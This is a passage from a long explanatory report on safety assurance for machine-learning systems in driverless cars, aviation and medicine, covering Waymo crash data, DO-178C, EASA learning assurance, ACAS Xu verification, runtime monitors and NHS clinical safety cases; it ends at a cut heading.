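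The IIHS study is a useful check because Waymo has an obvious interest in its own safety record. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The figures depend partly on how the researchers judged, from each crash report, whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

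### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing Waymo's expensive vehicles with this benchmark mainly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study by the insurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles overall and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, though Waymo helped conduct the study. Nobody has the mileage data needed for a similar comparison with sober drivers.

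The comparison also covers a limited range of driving. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only mapped urban roads. None of the cities has much snow, and the benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also combines the results of many software versions, so the figures cannot show whether the latest one is as safe as the average.

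A low crash rate can also hide dangerous behaviour that has not yet injured anyone. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents, Infobae reports. Waymo's cars, for example, have repeatedly passed stopped school buses. A school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fix, but most of the incidents regulators are now reviewing happened after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

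An indicator of the kind UL 4600 requires would count all of these incidents, while the crash rate would include only those that ended in a crash. Waymo says its crash comparison doesn't establish whether the cars are safe enough. The company decides this before each release, using its own safety framework and safety case.

### Who has to prove what

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). UN Regulation 185 suits countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in the UK and the European Union, and it requires a safety case for approval. A parallel technical regulation suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it binds manufacturers only once a country writes it into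 national law. It also requires a safety case, along with a safety management system, simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

According to a GlobalAutoRegs session report, Japan's representative explained that the draft UN rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This lets the rules cover very different vehicles, but much then depends on how well the approving authority can judge a safety case. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation (FIA), calls the rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

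The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle can legally drive itself. The government must set safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than Waymo's benchmark, which includes careless and drunk drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that takes responsibility for how it drives. The Act leaves it to later regulations to set out what evidence is required. The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended requiring a safety case. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

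In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and don't need federal approval or a safety case before selling them. Since 2021, companies running driverless cars have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could calculate crash rates for Waymo but not for its competitors. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

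Federal regulators act mainly after a defect appears, through investigations and recalls. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls, one because its cars could enter closed freeway lanes and the other because of how they responded to police directing traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had finished its software update for hand signals on 6 November, but was still working on the fix for closed lanes when it filed the recalls.

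## How are aircraft systems that use machine learning assured?

Waymo judges its cars by their crash record, but airliners crash too rarely for anyone to judge a new aircraft system that way. Aviation regulators instead require that, before a system flies, any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable". By convention, this means a target of less than one per billion flight hours.

Regulators derived the figure from past accidents. Large aircraft were having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic. The limit for each one is therefore

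1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Hardware can meet this target through duplication. If each of three sensors has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. Duplication doesn't work for software, because three copies of a program contain the same mistakes and fail together. Testing can't show such a low failure rate, so regulators control how developers write and check the software.

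### Development assurance levels

Engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The worst effect determines the function's development assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for the failure, per flight hour | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion | Every decision, and each condition within it |
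| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | Below 1 in 10 million | Every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Below 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | Below 1 in 1,000 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | None | No requirement |

The targets apply to failures of the whole system. A developer meets the software requirements for level A by completing the work for that level. Nobody calculates a failure probability for the software and compares it with the target.

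The same software can need different assurance levels for different uses. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe an experimental system that uses a neural network to recognise which type of LED is connected to an aircraft's computer. They assign it level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires traceability. Developers must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they must be able to trace any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

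One example is the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after landing to reduce lift. A simplified requirement might be that they deploy only if the pilot has armed them and the wheels are either bearing weight or spinning. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for level A.

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
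| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, so they show that changing that one condition can change the result. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for wheel spin. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage.

Coverage is useful because developers write the tests from the requirements. If the tests never run some part of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

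None of these practices measures a failure rate. Goodloe's NASA paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, credits them with helping to make air travel extraordinarily safe, but that safety record doesn't show how much each practice contributes. The process also can't make up for bad requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the flight control software pushed the nose down in response to a single sensor, as its designers had specified, but the sensor's readings were wrong.

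### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose a company builds a camera system that finds the runway during landing. The company can easily write the first requirement, such as that the system must locate the runway to within a few metres. Under DO-178C, engineers would then refine this requirement until a programmer could turn it into code. They can't do that here because nobody can state which combinations of pixel values show a runway, just as nobody can state which ones show a brain haemorrhage.

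The next difficulty is traceability. The network's code multiplies and adds numbers, and the same code could recognise runways or birds, depending on its parameters. No engineer can point to the parameters that implement a particular requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies this as a gap in current certification.

Coverage then loses its meaning. A typical unit in the network calculates

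output = max(0, weighted sum of its inputs)

and a single image runs nearly every line of code. Testers can set a harder goal, such as switching on every unit at least once, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. If the company had trained the same network on scrambled labels, it would run the same code and could pass the same coverage check while being useless at finding runways.

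So testers also lose their means of finding unintended behaviour. If a network had learned to look for a car park beside the runway, there would be no unused code to reveal this.

### EASA's concept paper

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, proposed a replacement for the parts of this process that fail. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can act automatically, but a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3, it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. EASA has since added a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background.

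These AI levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, much as the FDA separates a product's independence from the consequences of an error. A Level 1 system that only advises the pilot could still need a high assurance level if the pilot had no time to check its advice.

For the learned part, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. The model must meet its requirements, perform well on data it has not seen and stay reliable when conditions vary. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA's version is a W:

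1. Engineers define the conditions in which the system will operate and derive requirements for the data.
2. They collect the data and check that the data are correct and cover those conditions.
3. They train the model and test it on separate data.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because the conversion can change its answers.
5. They test the whole system against the original requirements.

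The runway company would have to show that its images covered the runways, weather and light in which the system would be used. This requirement makes the data much easier to review. But the evidence about the finished model is still largely statistical, so it has the same limits as other test results.

EASA therefore restricts where companies can use such models. It said it would initially accept models trained on labelled data only at level C or below, and models trained without labels only at level D, so a learned function could not be the only thing preventing a crash.

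EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft covers Level 3 systems and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay about the draft, reports that a system with a proven overall safety benefit could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless a failure would be catastrophic. This could help a useful warning system reach pilots sooner. But its developer would have to prove the benefit with less assurance evidence than usual, and a new system has little service experience.

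### Rules and standards still in draft

The concept papers are not binding. In November 2025, EASA published a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal would initially limit how critical a learned function could be and would ban safety-related systems from learning in service. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March, EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and a second proposal would follow.

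The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It favours starting with low-risk uses and does not set certification requirements. Luettig and colleagues describe the FAA as gaining experience on individual projects before it writes guidance.

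The FAA also supports a more flexible approach called Overarching Properties, in which a company argues that its system has three properties: the intended behaviour is right, the system carries it out correctly, and anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last property is especially hard to show for a network, because nobody can tell which of its parameters it needs. When Luettig and colleagues applied the approach to their LED system, they found several gaps in the safety argument.

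ARP6983/ED-324 is a joint standard from the industry bodies SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe. It would give developers detailed steps, but its first issue covers only models trained on labelled data and frozen before use, up to level C. For air traffic control software, it would go one level higher than EASA's 2024 paper. The first issue leaves out security and human factors.

Progress on the standard has been slow. The committee began work in 2019, and its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, it aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 the EUROCAE working group's page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

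### Proofs about ACAS Xu

Mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no test can do. Consider a tiny network with one input x between 0 and 1, two units and one output y:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − 2x)

y = a + b

To prove that y never exceeds 1, an engineer splits all possible inputs into three cases, according to which units are on. If x is above 0.5, only the first unit is on and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below 0.5, only the second is on and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. If x is exactly 0.5, both are off and y is 0.

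The best-known application is to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

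Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used an automatic solver to prove rules about these networks. One rule, which they proved for 42 of the networks, was that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is almost directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The proof covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the other aircraft. At those speeds, the two would meet in less than a second, so the rule covers a very small part of what the system has to do. The solver also found an input that broke another rule, which gave the developers a specific fault to investigate.

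A proof about one piece of advice also doesn't show that the drone will avoid the other aircraft, because that depends on what both aircraft do over the following seconds.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units that can each be on or off, which gives 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The solver rules out most of them without checking each one, but one proof still took about two days and another attempt ran out of time. In the worst case, each extra unit doubles the work. Image networks can have millions of units, and a single CT image has 262,144 inputs, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network.

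Faster methods calculate a range that certainly contains the answer. In the tiny network, a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the simplest of these methods gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y never exceeds 1. In a large network, the extra width can build up from layer to layer.

Even a much faster solver would need a rule to prove. For images, researchers usually prove that small changes don't alter the answer:

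if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, then N(x) = N(x₀)

Here x₀ is one image, N is the network's answer and δ is the largest change allowed. If the network misses the runway in x₀, the proof guarantees only that it will also miss the runway in nearly identical images, and it doesn't cover images of a different runway.

ACAS Xu is easier to assure because engineers already knew how to build a collision-avoidance system without machine learning, so they could write down what it should do. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) note in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the aviation industry also wants to use machine learning for problems conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as seeing in poor visibility. Proofs are hardest to obtain for those problems.

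### Enclosing the network in a monitor

A company can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong and build a conventional monitor around it. The monitor checks each command or the aircraft's position, and switches to a simpler backup if the aircraft is about to break a safety rule. Goodloe gives the example of a learned autopilot that must stay inside a defined area. The monitor can work without information about how the network chose its route. But it must act early, because a drone flying at 20 metres per second that takes three seconds to turn back could travel another 60 metres.

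If the network gives a dangerous command once every 100 hours, the monitor and backup together must fail on fewer than one in ten million of those occasions to keep catastrophic failures below one per billion hours. The monitor follows written rules, so engineers can develop it to level A under DO-178C.

This works only if a computer can check the rule while the system is running. A monitor can check whether a drone has left its area but, as Goodloe points out, not whether a classifier has correctly identified a bird. For the runway system, a monitor could compare the camera's estimate of the aircraft's position with satellite navigation, but it would stop working if the satellite signal failed, which is when the pilot would most need the camera. In medicine, a monitor could have rejected the PNG files that caused errors in the Toronto kidney model, but it could not have checked whether each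 kidney was obstructed.

The backup must also be safe, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air while someone investigates a problem. During a landing, it can usually climb away and try again.

### What regulators have approved

In November 2024, Luettig and colleagues wrote that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product where the ordinary rules don't fit. No learned function at level A or B is publicly known to have been certified, and EASA's 2024 limits would not allow one. A 2026 US government research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

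Machine learning tools may be easier to introduce for work on the ground. EASA's examples include software that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An inspector who examined every X-ray could meet that condition, but if the inspector looked only at the images the software had flagged, nobody would check the rest, and the tool would need qualification to a level that matched the risk.

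## Why do medicine's standards differ, and should they move closer?

A haemorrhage detector, a driverless taxi and a runway camera may contain similar neural networks, but their makers must meet very different requirements.

| | Medicine | Cars | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is acceptable | Benefits outweigh risks for the intended use | Remaining risk is low enough; UK law aims for at least the safety of a careful, competent driver | Each failure is rarer than a target, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |
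| Main evidence | Accuracy on stored cases, similarity to an older product, sometimes a trial | Simulation, track tests and miles driven | Records of controlled development, with tests linked to requirements |
| Operating conditions | Statement of intended use | Operational design domain | Certified operating limits |
| Who answers for the whole system | Manufacturer, hospital and clinician share it | The manufacturer or operator, if there is no driver | The manufacturer for the design, the airline for its operation |
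| Updates | Fresh review of major changes, unless the regulator approved a plan in advance | In the US, companies release them without prior approval | Reassessment before the new version flies |
| Incidents | Manufacturers and staff report them; hospitals mostly investigate themselves | Companies report crashes to a regulator, which can investigate | Reporting is mandatory and investigators are independent |
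| Safety case | NHS standards require one; most device approvals do not | New UN rules require one for driverless vehicles; US law does not | Developers mostly follow set standards instead |

### Patients are already ill

Rogers (2011), an anaesthetist and flying instructor, compares medicine and flying in *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation*. Pilots don't take off if the weather or the equipment falls short of the standard, and they don't consult the passengers. But surgeons sometimes operate on a dying patient who has accepted the danger. Oliver (2018), in *Are comparisons between acute healthcare and the aviation industry invidious?*, adds that emergency hospitals have to treat everyone who arrives, even when they are short of staff.

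Keeping a useful tool out of a hospital can therefore harm patients too. In the invented hospital, a tool of average accuracy saved the average haemorrhage patient about 102 minutes of waiting. With 500 such patients a year, a one-year delay in approving the tool would add 850 hours to their combined wait. A regulator who looked only at how often the tool failed would ignore those hours, so medical regulators weigh benefit against risk.

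Failure targets also require people to agree on what counts as a failure. This is hard for sepsis, because clinicians disagree about treatment. Habli and colleagues add that nurses adjust the treatment from minute to minute, and that opinion has been moving from fluids towards drugs that raise blood pressure. The problem is much smaller for the haemorrhage tool, because a scan usually either shows a bleed or doesn't.

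### Nobody controls the whole system

Airlines fly standard aircraft, and their pilots fly only the types they have trained on, but the maker of a haemorrhage tool can't choose the hospital's scanners or decide how many radiologists work at night. Patients also vary more than aircraft do. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), a paper by clinicians and Lufthansa flight safety staff, adds that aviation has well-funded central bodies to oversee safety, while healthcare's equivalents are more fragmented.

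Medicine has relied on clinicians to handle this variety. The National Academies note that imaging tools commonly advise a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. They consider this inconsistent with much safety-critical engineering, where developers should show that a system is safe before deploying it, without counting on a person to step in. Cars with drivers are a partial exception, because engineers also assume when setting integrity levels that a driver can prevent some crashes.

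Habli and colleagues describe the dilemma this creates. The tool adds little if clinicians take the time to form their own opinion, but they are not a safeguard if they accept its advice blindly. Unlike a sepsis treatment recommender, a triage flag avoids this dilemma, because it is useful even if the radiologist then reads the scan completely independently.

The safeguard can also weaken with use. Ong and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When the doctors worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the drop. Hospitals could check for the effect by regularly testing clinicians without the tool. The UK's diabetic eye screening programme already tests the people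 who grade its images.

### Harm is hard to attribute

In 2022, a person who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the National Academies. *Investigating the investigations*, a study of how hospitals examine serious incidents, reports that healthcare harms about one patient in 20 and that about half of that harm is preventable. Yet a plane crash attracts far more attention, because it can kill many people at once and is obviously a failure.

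Oliver points out that many hospital patients deteriorate or die even when nobody makes a serious mistake. Suppose 150 of the invented hospital's 500 haemorrhage patients die in a typical year. Chance alone could easily change that number by 10, so nobody would notice if delays caused by the tool led to five more deaths.

This is one reason medicine relies on controlled trials. A trial can detect harm or benefit across a group even if nobody can tell which patients were harmed or helped. Trials suit medicine because deaths, strokes and missed cancers are common enough to count. Plane crashes are so rare that an airline could not run a trial large enough to compare the crash rates of two autopilots.

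### What cars and aviation could learn from trials

Critics of Waymo's crash record question whether its human benchmark is fair. For common events such as injury crashes, a city could settle part of the dispute by randomly assigning ride requests to a robotaxi or a human taxi driver. If the published injury-crash rates held, 5 million miles in each group would produce about 3 crashes for the robotaxis and 19 for the human drivers. At five miles a ride, each group would need a million rides. Both groups would drive in similar places and at similar times of day, though professional drivers might be safer than the drivers in Waymo's benchmark.

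Car companies could test updates by sending a new version to a random half of the fleet and comparing how often cars in each half braked sharply or needed help. Aviation companies could randomly assign pilots in simulators to different versions of a cockpit warning.

Trials also require independent review. Institutional review boards approve research on people before it starts and review it again as plans change, and the National Academies want an equivalent for groups that deploy machine learning in safety-critical systems. Pedestrians near a robotaxi have not agreed to take part in a test, so the case for outside review is at least as strong there as in medicine. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) also treats clinical research as a model for evaluating AI, but warns that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than in clinical trials.

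### The case for borrowing from engineering

Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case is essential for clinical AI because writing one exposes unstated assumptions, including judgments about how much risk to accept. They also criticise engineers who study technical faults, such as a model's poor performance on new data, without tracing how those faults could injure patients. In their view, developers and safety engineers should share moral accountability for harm, because clinicians neither control how an AI system reaches its advice nor fully understand it. They want the evidence in a safety case to keep changing after deployment, rather than for medicine to copy a fixed safety case from another industry, because a tool can change how clinicians work and so invalidate the original assumptions.

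The National Academies argue that ordinary machine learning falls short of safety-critical standards because training for a low average error can sacrifice accuracy on rare cases. They propose listing the situations a system will encounter and setting a separate error limit for each, with stricter limits where errors do more harm. For the haemorrhage tool, a developer might set a stricter limit for large bleeds that need immediate surgery than for small, stable ones. Separate limits would be useful even if they were all far looser than aviation's.

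Medicine has already borrowed from aviation with some success. *Safety in Healthcare*, a review of these borrowings, describes a study in which checklists before key stages of surgery reduced complications and deaths.

### Cost, delay and impossible targets

Safety work costs money whether or not it prevents harm. If an assessment costs £500,000, the maker of a tool used in 500 hospitals has to recover £1,000 from each, but the maker of a tool for a rare disease used in five has to recover £100,000 from each. Such costs would keep some useful tools from reaching patients. In *Counterheroism, Common Knowledge, and Ergonomics* (2011), Lewis, Vaithianathan and colleagues favour wider use of aviation's methods but also offer a framework for comparing the costs and benefits of each one. The National Academies also accept that setting the level of tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation.

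A strict failure target could also exclude tools that are better than people. If radiologists miss one haemorrhage in 50, a rule that software must miss fewer than one in a million would reject a detector that missed one in 1,000. This is a good objection to applying aviation's numbers to a diagnostic model, but a weaker one to using engineering methods in general. Aviation engineers set a target for how often the harm may occur, then combine several imperfect safeguards to meet it.

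Critics of the comparison with aviation also point to the patients. Sensible Medicine's *Comparing the Healthcare and Airline Industries*, a guest post by an intensive care doctor, describes a woman admitted with pneumonia who turned out to be having a heart attack, although she had never had chest pain. Her doctors could not send her home to wait until her symptoms fitted a protocol. Rogers similarly argues that in an emergency pilots can usually see from the cockpit computers what has gone wrong, whereas doctors have to work it out. These are strong reasons to let clinicians depart from procedures, but they don't excuse a manufacturer from testing its software.

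### Who investigates when something goes wrong

Rogers opposes copying most of aviation's methods but thinks its confidential reporting of errors and near misses would transfer well to medicine. Aviation also protects the people who speak to its investigators. Oliver describes how the High Court refused police access to records from the air accident investigators' inquiry into the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, which killed 11 people. By contrast, hospitals' internal reports and doctors' written reflections had been used in manslaughter cases against doctors.

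In England, the government set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2016 and appointed the former head of air accident investigation to lead it, but most hospitals still investigate their own incidents. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* found that investigators tended to focus on what individuals did, and that a third of their recommendations were to review a policy or educate staff. A hospital that investigated a missed haemorrhage this way might remind radiologists to check unflagged scans and never discover that an update had broken the tool.

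*Taking Off with AI* (Bondi-Kelly, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) proposes an independent body to audit health AI systems that malfunction, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. The board investigates accidents, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, enforces aviation rules. For cars, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both investigates defects and enforces safety rules. Bondi-Kelly and colleagues also want to give clinicians limited immunity when they report unsafe tools, as pilots have for unintentional errors, according to Ouyang in *Stratospheric safety standards*.

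There is little evidence that such reforms would help. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* notes that reviews have consistently found little evidence that existing incident reporting systems made patients safer, and that nobody has shown that protecting witnesses would do so. The reforms may suit software better than most of medicine, though. If an investigator finds a fault in a haemorrhage tool, the manufacturer can correct it in every hospital that uses the same version, whereas thousands of surgeons may need to change their habits after a surgical error. To find the fault, the investigator would need a log of each scan's file format, the software version, the score and the time a radiologist opened the scan.

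### Three questions about the head CT tool

A car engineer would want to know the conditions in which the tool works and whether it can detect a scan from outside them. Aircraft landing systems have limits of this kind, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use them. The tool's manufacturer would have to list the scanners, file formats and patients it covers, then build a detector that sends any other scan to the ordinary queue. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 10,000 scans a year fall outside the limits. A detector that caught 90% of them would let 20 through. If it also wrongly rejected 1% of the other 9,800, about 98 scans could not be prioritised, including about five with a haemorrhage. Testing the detector would require a separate collection of unsuitable scans. The National Academies warn that nobody can check before deployment whether such a collection represents the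 unexpected cases that will arise in use.

An aviation engineer would start with the harm and work backwards. Suppose the tool misses 25 haemorrhages a year, one in ten of those scans then waits more than four hours, and in half of these cases no doctor phones to hurry the radiologist. The dangerous delay would occur

25 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1.25 times a year

or in about one haemorrhage in 400. To support this figure, the hospital would need records of waiting times and phone calls, as well as evidence that the two are independent. They may not be, because doctors have less time to phone on a busy night. The hospital could also add an alarm for any emergency head scan that remained unread after an hour. Like the monitor around an aircraft's neural network, the alarm would work however the tool had scored the scan, provided that a radiologist was free to respond.

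A clinical researcher would ask whether patients do better with the tool than without it. If the tool reduced deaths among haemorrhage patients from 30% to 28%, a trial would need about 8,000 of them in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many would take 32 hospitals a year, and a trial that switched the tool on and off by the week would need somewhat more patients. The trial would also have to follow patients without a haemorrhage, because the tool delays the reading of their scans. It would test whether faster reading saves lives, which neither engineer's evidence would show, but it would probably not reveal a fault that affected one scanner.

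### Which differences should remain

Medicine has to weigh benefit against risk because untreated patients also suffer harm. Some uncertainty about correct answers is also inherent in clinical work, though much less for a haemorrhage than for sepsis. Medicine has good reasons to keep its trials and to reject a single failure target for every tool.

Other differences have more to do with history. Flying was once dangerous too. Ouyang reports that the US had 51 fatal aviation accidents in 1929, equivalent to about 7,000 a year today. Congress built the present system of separate investigation and enforcement over decades. *The Moment of Patient Safety* reports that aviation became a key comparison for British healthcare policy only around 2000. The nature of illness doesn't prevent a hospital from logging software versions or a manufacturer from making its tool reject an unfamiliar file format.

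Medicine's divided responsibility is also partly historical. Airlines don't design their aircraft either, but aviation law gives the manufacturer and the airline separate duties. The contracts proposed by the UK's National Commission could make the duties of a hospital and its supplier equally clear, although hospitals combine equipment from far more suppliers than airlines do. Ong and colleagues suggest going further by regulating the clinician and the AI together. That makes sense for a tool whose safety depends on how clinicians respond to it, but regulators would have to assess training and staffing as well as software.

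The case for moving closer to engineering's standards is strongest for products that act without a clinician. Like an aircraft manufacturer, the maker of software that reports normal X-rays by itself should have to show how often the software could miss a serious injury and what else would protect the patient. For a tool that only reorders the queue of scans waiting to be read, stated operating limits, an alarm for scans that have waited too long and a good incident log would probably achieve more than requiring aviation's level of proof.

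## How is a clinical safety case built?

Operating limits, an alarm for unread scans and a good incident log would make the head CT tool safer, but somebody still has to decide whether they make it safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it.

### Claims, evidence and the links between them

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tool flags at least 90% of haemorrhages at this hospital". Evidence is a fact or document that supports the claim, such as a test report. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as the rule that connects the two. Writers of safety cases can easily leave this rule out, because a good test score seems to prove the claim on its own. For the head CT tool, the rule would be that the test scans resemble the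 scans the tool will read next year.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each part its own shape.

| Part | Shape | Example for the head CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, which GSN calls a goal | Rectangle | The tool flags at least 90% of haemorrhages |
| Strategy: how a claim divides into smaller ones | Parallelogram | Argue separately for each scanner |
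| Evidence, which GSN calls a solution | Circle | Test results on 200 haemorrhages |
| Context: what the claim applies to | Rounded rectangle | Adult head scans, software version 3 |
| Assumption: something taken as true without proof | Oval marked A | The radiologists' diagnoses are correct |
| Justification: the reason for a choice | Oval marked J | Why 90% is high enough |

Arrows run from the main claim at the top, through smaller claims, to the evidence at the bottom. A small diamond under a claim means the argument for it is unfinished.

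A reviewer can check the diagram by asking, for each claim, whether everything below it could be true and the claim still be false. Suppose the top claim is that the tool gets haemorrhages read sooner, and the only evidence is the tool's accuracy. An accurate tool would not get scans read sooner if the hospital's network lost its flags, so the argument also needs a claim that the network delivers them. The notation makes such gaps easier to see, but it does not guarantee that the argument is sound.

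### The NHS standards

In England, two standards require safety cases for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that uses the product. Both organisations must keep a hazard log, which lists every known hazard with its causes, possible harm, risk rating and controls. Each also writes a clinical safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence at a particular point, such as before the product goes live.

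A clinical safety officer reviews the risks and signs off the product as safe to use. The officer must currently be a registered health or care professional. This gives someone who understands patients a formal role in the decision, though few clinicians have training in machine learning.

The manufacturer and the hospital each need a safety case because the hospital doesn't know which scans the model was trained on, and the manufacturer doesn't know how many radiologists work on a Sunday night. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that under ISO 14971 a manufacturer can keep its risk documents private if it discloses the remaining risks in the labelling or instructions. Under DCB0129, it must give the hospital its safety case report. NHS guidance tells hospitals to check that the manufacturer complies with DCB0129 and not to adopt technology that doesn't meet the standards.

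The legal duty is weaker than this advice suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a power to require compliance, which came into force in July 2025, and extended it to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future versions to use this power.

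Both standards are under review. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them wanted clinical risk management to remain mandatory. They identified AI governance as a serious gap and considered current compliance checks insufficient. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

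In its questionnaire, NHS England asked whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements, whether people who are not registered professionals could become safety officers, and whether the guidance should cover AI. It also asked whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. Exempting devices would reduce duplicate work for manufacturers that already follow ISO 14971. But the maker of the haemorrhage tool would no longer have to show the hospital its safety case report, unless another rule or a contract required it.

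### Going through each step with HAZOP

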